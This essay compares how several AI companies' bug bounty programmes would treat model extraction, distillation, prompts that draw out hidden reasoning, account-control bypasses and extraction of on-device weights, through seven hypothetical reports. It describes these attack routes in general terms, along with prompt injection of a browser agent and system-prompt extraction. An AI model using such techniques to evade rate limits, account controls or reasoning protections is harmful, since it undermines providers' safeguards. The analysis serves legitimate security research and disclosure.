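Only two reasons explain why companies have treated query-based extraction as a reportable flaw. The finding was new to them, and they could fix the problem. Carlini and colleagues told OpenAI and Google something they apparently didn't know, and both companies could act on it. A demonstration that a student model can learn from ordinary answers tells companies nothing new and gives them nothing to fix. If the companies' rules make sense, it is because a bounty pays for information that lets them fix something.

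The size of the loss is a reason for a company to care about a finding and should affect how much it pays, but distillation may well cost companies more than break-ins do. Proof makes a bounty easier to run. Authorisation and the law mostly distinguish a typical break-in from a typical distillation campaign, and neither classifies extraction correctly.

This is also a reason to doubt some of the rules. Google reportedly rewards only the theft of complete parameters, which makes sense if the purpose is to measure the loss but much less sense if it is to learn about flaws. Google can learn exactly what to change from a report of an API that leaks part of one layer, but if someone submits a complete set of weights and can't explain how they got out, it learns only that there is a leak somewhere.

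## Which findings fall between theft and copying?

On 25 March, OpenAI opened a second bounty, the Safety Bug Bounty, for problems that could cause harm even if they don't count as security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). Much of it concerns AI agents, such as a browser assistant that leaks its user's data after following a hidden instruction. The program also accepts two kinds of finding that are relevant to distillation.

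Two kinds of findings fall between theft and copying. The first is a model output that reveals "proprietary information related to reasoning". The second is a way around OpenAI's account controls, including getting past anti-automation checks, manipulating signals of how trustworthy an account is, and evading restrictions, suspensions and bans. Quinn, in *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*, adds broken rate limits and bugs that let someone create accounts in bulk. OpenAI doesn't mention distillation in its announcement, and account controls also help against spam and fraud, so the connection to distillation is an inference.

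### What a distiller gains when these barriers fail

If a student model is learning to solve mathematical puzzles and the teacher model's answer is a single number, the training software can correct the student on only a few tokens. If the distiller also has the 2,000 tokens of reasoning behind the number, the software can correct the student at every step.

Account controls limit how many answers a distiller can collect. If a company allows each account 100 requests a day, collecting a million answers in 30 days takes 334 accounts. Anti-automation checks make it harder for one person to open and run them all with software. Bans force the distiller to keep replacing accounts, unless they can reactivate banned ones.

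OpenAI will pay someone who reports a failure of either barrier, even if nobody has trained a model on what got through. According to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*, a report must describe a design or implementation issue that an attacker could use to cause material harm, and the issue must have clear steps to fix it. OpenAI told researchers that it pays for bug fixes, not for "requests for general product improvements". By that standard, a sequence of messages that makes a model print its reasoning is a bug, while reporting that other models can learn from GPT's answers is closer to requesting a different product.

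SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* gives the programme's maximum reward as $7,500, for severe issues that researchers can reproduce consistently. Quinn mentions that figure in connection with agents, so it is unclear whether a reasoning leak could earn as much. In its first few days, the programme paid for two reports, at an average of $500. Quinn says OpenAI's security bounty pays up to $100,000, so a break-in that exposed a checkpoint could earn far more than a reasoning leak.

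### Seven reports, read against the rules

The table applies the published rules of five organisations to seven hypothetical reports. The entries are interpretations, and none of the organisations has decided these cases. Each entry assumes that the finder reports the problem first, follows the testing rules and has worked on a confidential model that the programme covers. "Likely" means the organisation would probably accept the report. In Microsoft's column, it means only that Microsoft would probably rate the finding as a vulnerability, since its severity scale doesn't set rewards.

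| Report | Google | Microsoft | OpenAI | Anthropic | 0DIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden dimension inferred from log-probabilities | Unlikely | Possible | Possible | Unclear | Possible |
| One full layer recovered | Unlikely | Likely | Possible | Unclear | Likely |
| Full logits recovered from a limited interface | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possible | Unclear | Unlikely |
| Functional copy of a small classifier | Unlikely | Likely | Unclear | Unclear | Unlikely |
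| Student trained on a million answers | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Hidden reasoning drawn out by a prompt | Unlikely | Unlikely | Likely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| A way to open accounts in bulk | Likely | Outside its AI scale | Likely | Possible | Unlikely |

Anthropic's column is mostly "unclear" because its May 2026 policy covers "infrastructure and code" and excludes "model content and responses", and the first four reports don't clearly fit either category.

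### A width, a layer and a full set of scores

A researcher who infers a model's hidden dimension has learned one number about its architecture. Google now asks for "complete, confidential model parameters", according to Briefly, and the hidden dimension isn't a parameter. The researcher would have had a better case in 2023, when Google (2023) accepted the "exact architecture or weights", if an exact hidden dimension counted as part of the architecture.

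The other organisations leave more room for such findings. Microsoft covers inferring "the architecture or weights", and 0DIN covers "deducing" architectural details. OpenAI's safety programme has a catch-all for vulnerabilities that "expose other OpenAI proprietary information". OpenAI evidently regards the widths of some models as proprietary, since it asked Carlini and colleagues to withhold two of the five they had measured. A researcher would find it harder to show material harm, because Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences even from extracting the whole last layer.

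Recovering the whole last layer improves the researcher's chances at 0DIN in particular. 0DIN calls the category "Weights and Layers Disclosure", which suggests that one layer may be enough, although the description doesn't make this clear. Microsoft's category also fits, because the researcher has inferred real weights accurately.

At OpenAI, the same researcher could use either the safety programme's catch-all category or the security bounty's exception for academic research, under which OpenAI may reward papers on "the disclosure of model weights". The exception suits a new method, while a single leaky endpoint now fits better in the safety programme. Google's criteria use the word "complete", which excludes a single layer, however accurately it is recovered.

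Full logits are a stranger case, because they can be used to find the width and the layer but aren't weights themselves. In Microsoft's scale, the category for inferred information covers training data, architecture, weights and inputs, but not logits. Logits don't count as parameters under Google's or 0DIN's rules either.

If the data covered enough prompts, the researcher could run one more calculation on it and report the model's width instead. The queries, the leak and the fix would be the same, but the report would now fit categories at Microsoft and 0DIN. Although a sensible panel would treat both reports alike, the researcher would still be wise to do the calculation.

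Outcomes would also change if the scores came from a debugging option left on by mistake. OpenAI sends reports of access to data "beyond authorized permissions" to its security bounty, and Anthropic could treat the option as a flaw in its code. The 2024 attack is hard to classify because it combined two documented features, which doesn't exceed any permission.

### A copied classifier and a trained student

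Suppose a company filters spam with a small private model, and an outsider builds a copy that makes the same decisions. Microsoft's example of model stealing is a "functionally equivalent copy" made using only a model's responses. That description fits the copied spam filter much better than it fits anything researchers have done to a large language model.

If the filter is a logistic regression, the outsider has the complete and exact parameters that Google asks for. But Infosecurity Magazine reports that Google's AI programme covers only generative AI, so a spam filter falls outside it. 0DIN's bounty is also for generative AI.

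The outsider might do better to report what the copy makes possible. In the March 2025 version of its abuse rules, Google accepted cases where an attacker could "reliably trigger a misclassification in a security control" for malicious use. With a copy of the filter, a spammer can test thousands of wordings until some get through, without Google seeing the attempts. The wordings that also reliably get past the real filter would make a good report, which could describe how the copy was used to find them.

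The kind of copying that companies complain about most, such as training a student model on a million of Gemini's answers, is the least likely to earn a bounty. Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) reports that Google calls similar conduct "model extraction" and considers it intellectual property theft, a position that Ars Technica found somewhat loaded.

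Google also rewards reports of "model theft", which means taking the model's own parameters. A demonstration of distillation would not qualify, because the student model it produces has different parameters. Google's threat researchers drew much the same distinction between attackers' methods. PYMNTS's *Google Warns Against Thieves Using APIs to Clone AI Models* quotes their explanation that thieves once had to break into companies to steal trade secrets but can now use "legitimate API access" to try to clone some of a model's capabilities.

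None of the other rules helps the student's creator. Microsoft would want a nearly identical copy, and the student has only roughly similar skills. OpenAI would have no particular bug to fix. Submitting the report would also give OpenAI evidence that the creator might have broken its ban on training competing models, and a safe harbor for testing within the rules might not protect them. If they had bypassed a rate limit to collect the million answers, though, they could report that bypass to OpenAI.

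### Leaked reasoning and bulk accounts

A prompt that draws out hidden reasoning closely matches the wording of OpenAI's safety programme. The same finding would be hard to qualify under OpenAI's security bounty, because it concerns the content of a response.

OpenAI's safety programme excludes jailbreaks, so OpenAI won't pay for a prompt that makes a model rude. It may pay for a similarly worded prompt that makes the model reveal its hidden reasoning, because eligibility depends on the output.

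It is easier for OpenAI than for the researcher to prove that a model leaked its reasoning, because OpenAI has the original text. A model can produce a convincing account of its reasoning that bears little relation to the original, and the researcher has nothing to compare it with.

The reproducibility condition may exclude leaks that still matter to a distiller. OpenAI's automated attacks on GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 0.2% of the time. A prompt with that success rate would hardly count as consistently reproducible, but a distiller who sent it a million times could collect about 2,000 pieces of reasoning.

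SecurityWeek reports that the safety programme follows the security bounty's rules with some additions. Under those rules, researchers must stop testing once a flaw exposes confidential OpenAI data, but they have to repeat a leak to prove that it is consistent. The closest anyone can get to meeting both requirements is probably to ask a few harmless questions in their own account, report the leak promptly and delete the results.

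The other four rulebooks have no category for reasoning. Microsoft and 0DIN each list a related finding, system prompt extraction, but exclude it or mark it as not applicable. Google's older rules accepted that finding when the prompt contained sensitive information, which might support an argument by analogy. But SecurityWeek reports that Google's AI programme excludes prompt injections and jailbreaks, so a reward is unlikely.

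Whether Anthropic accepts a report of exposed reasoning probably depends on how the reasoning was exposed. If Claude wrote it in reply to a clever prompt, Anthropic could reject the report because it concerns model responses. If the API decrypted a reasoning block that it should have rejected, as it did before Anthropic tightened its checks, the researcher has found a flaw in code.

A way to open accounts in bulk is more likely to earn a bounty, because companies were paying for such findings before distilling language models became a concern. Henson (2018) invited researchers to report ways to bypass Google's abuse, fraud and spam systems, and Google had already paid for some such reports over the previous two years. One example was bypassing account recovery at scale.

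Google's *What is an abuse risk?* explains that an attack counts as significant only if it can be scaled up or affects privacy. A trick for opening accounts in bulk can be scaled up. Google's reward depends on harm to users, so a researcher would probably earn more by describing the flaw as a route for spam than as a way to copy Gemini, even though the fix would be the same.

Anthropic might accept a report of a flaw in its sign-up code, but the flaw is hard to demonstrate because opening accounts under false details would break Anthropic's testing rules. It would be safer to explain the missing check and open one or two extra accounts with Anthropic's permission. 0DIN's listed categories cover attacks on models, not sign-up checks.

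### Where the line falls

In these readings, a finding's chance of earning a bounty depends more on whether the company tried to withhold what someone obtained than on how much of the model they obtained. A student model trained on a million answers may be worth more to a rival than a page of OpenAI's hidden reasoning, but the page would be more likely to earn a bounty because OpenAI already sells the answers.

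Companies can therefore change what counts as a leak by changing their products. Log-probabilities were a feature when OpenAI returned them to every customer who asked. GPT-6 Astra returns none, so a trick that made it do so would be a leak. If a developer shows customers all of a model's reasoning, nobody can report a leak of that reasoning, but the model also becomes easier to distill.

Bounty rules don't yet cover everything that companies now hide. Anthropic works to protect Claude's reasoning, but its bounty policy doesn't mention reasoning. It could follow OpenAI and make reasoning an exception to the exclusion for model responses. This would cost little, since Anthropic could set the reward and require a reproducible method.

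OpenAI's approach also has a drawback. People who learn that a company pays for leaked reasoning will send it many invented examples, which staff will have to check against the stored text. That seems manageable, because software could do most of the comparison.

### Weights on the user's own device

Companies also put small models on customers' devices, where theft is harder to distinguish from copying. Google ships Gemini Nano with some Android phones, and Apple's Foundation Models framework lets app developers use the language model that comes with Apple's devices. The weights have to be on the device for the model to run there. The company can encrypt them, but the device must be able to decrypt them, and the owner controls the hardware that does this.

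Neither Google nor Apple appears to have published a bounty rule on extracting these weights, so here too the existing rules need interpreting. Google's 2023 rules refer to a "confidential/proprietary model", as if the two words meant the same thing. A Google model on a phone is proprietary because the company owns it and can restrict its use, but it is hard to call a file confidential when millions of people have a copy. A finder could answer that encryption shows Google was trying to keep the weights secret, and that argument has some merit.

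Copying a file from one's own phone doesn't involve prompting a model, so it probably isn't an AI issue under Google's definition. Google also expects its abuse rules to exclude most reports of attacks that affect only the attacker's own experience, and no other user is involved here. The finder would therefore probably earn nothing for an unprotected file copied from their own device.

A researcher who reached the weights by breaking into the protected part of a phone that stores encryption keys would have a much stronger report, because the same hardware may guard payment details and passwords. The company would have good reason to pay for the hardware flaw, however little it valued the model.

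Mozilla's 0DIN is the only one of the five to list Apple's Foundation Models framework. It marks the system-prompt category as not applicable to the framework but leaves the $15,000 category for weights open. Read literally, the listing means Mozilla would pay for weights that a customer had taken from their own device. This is weak evidence that Mozilla intended the offer, because 0DIN also leaves the weights category open for Llama 4, whose weights are public.

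Paying for the first copy would also do little for Apple or Google. If a phone's owner extracts the weights and publishes them, an update can protect the next model but can't remove existing copies. A company that puts a model on phones should expect its weights to leak and leave out anything it needs to keep secret.
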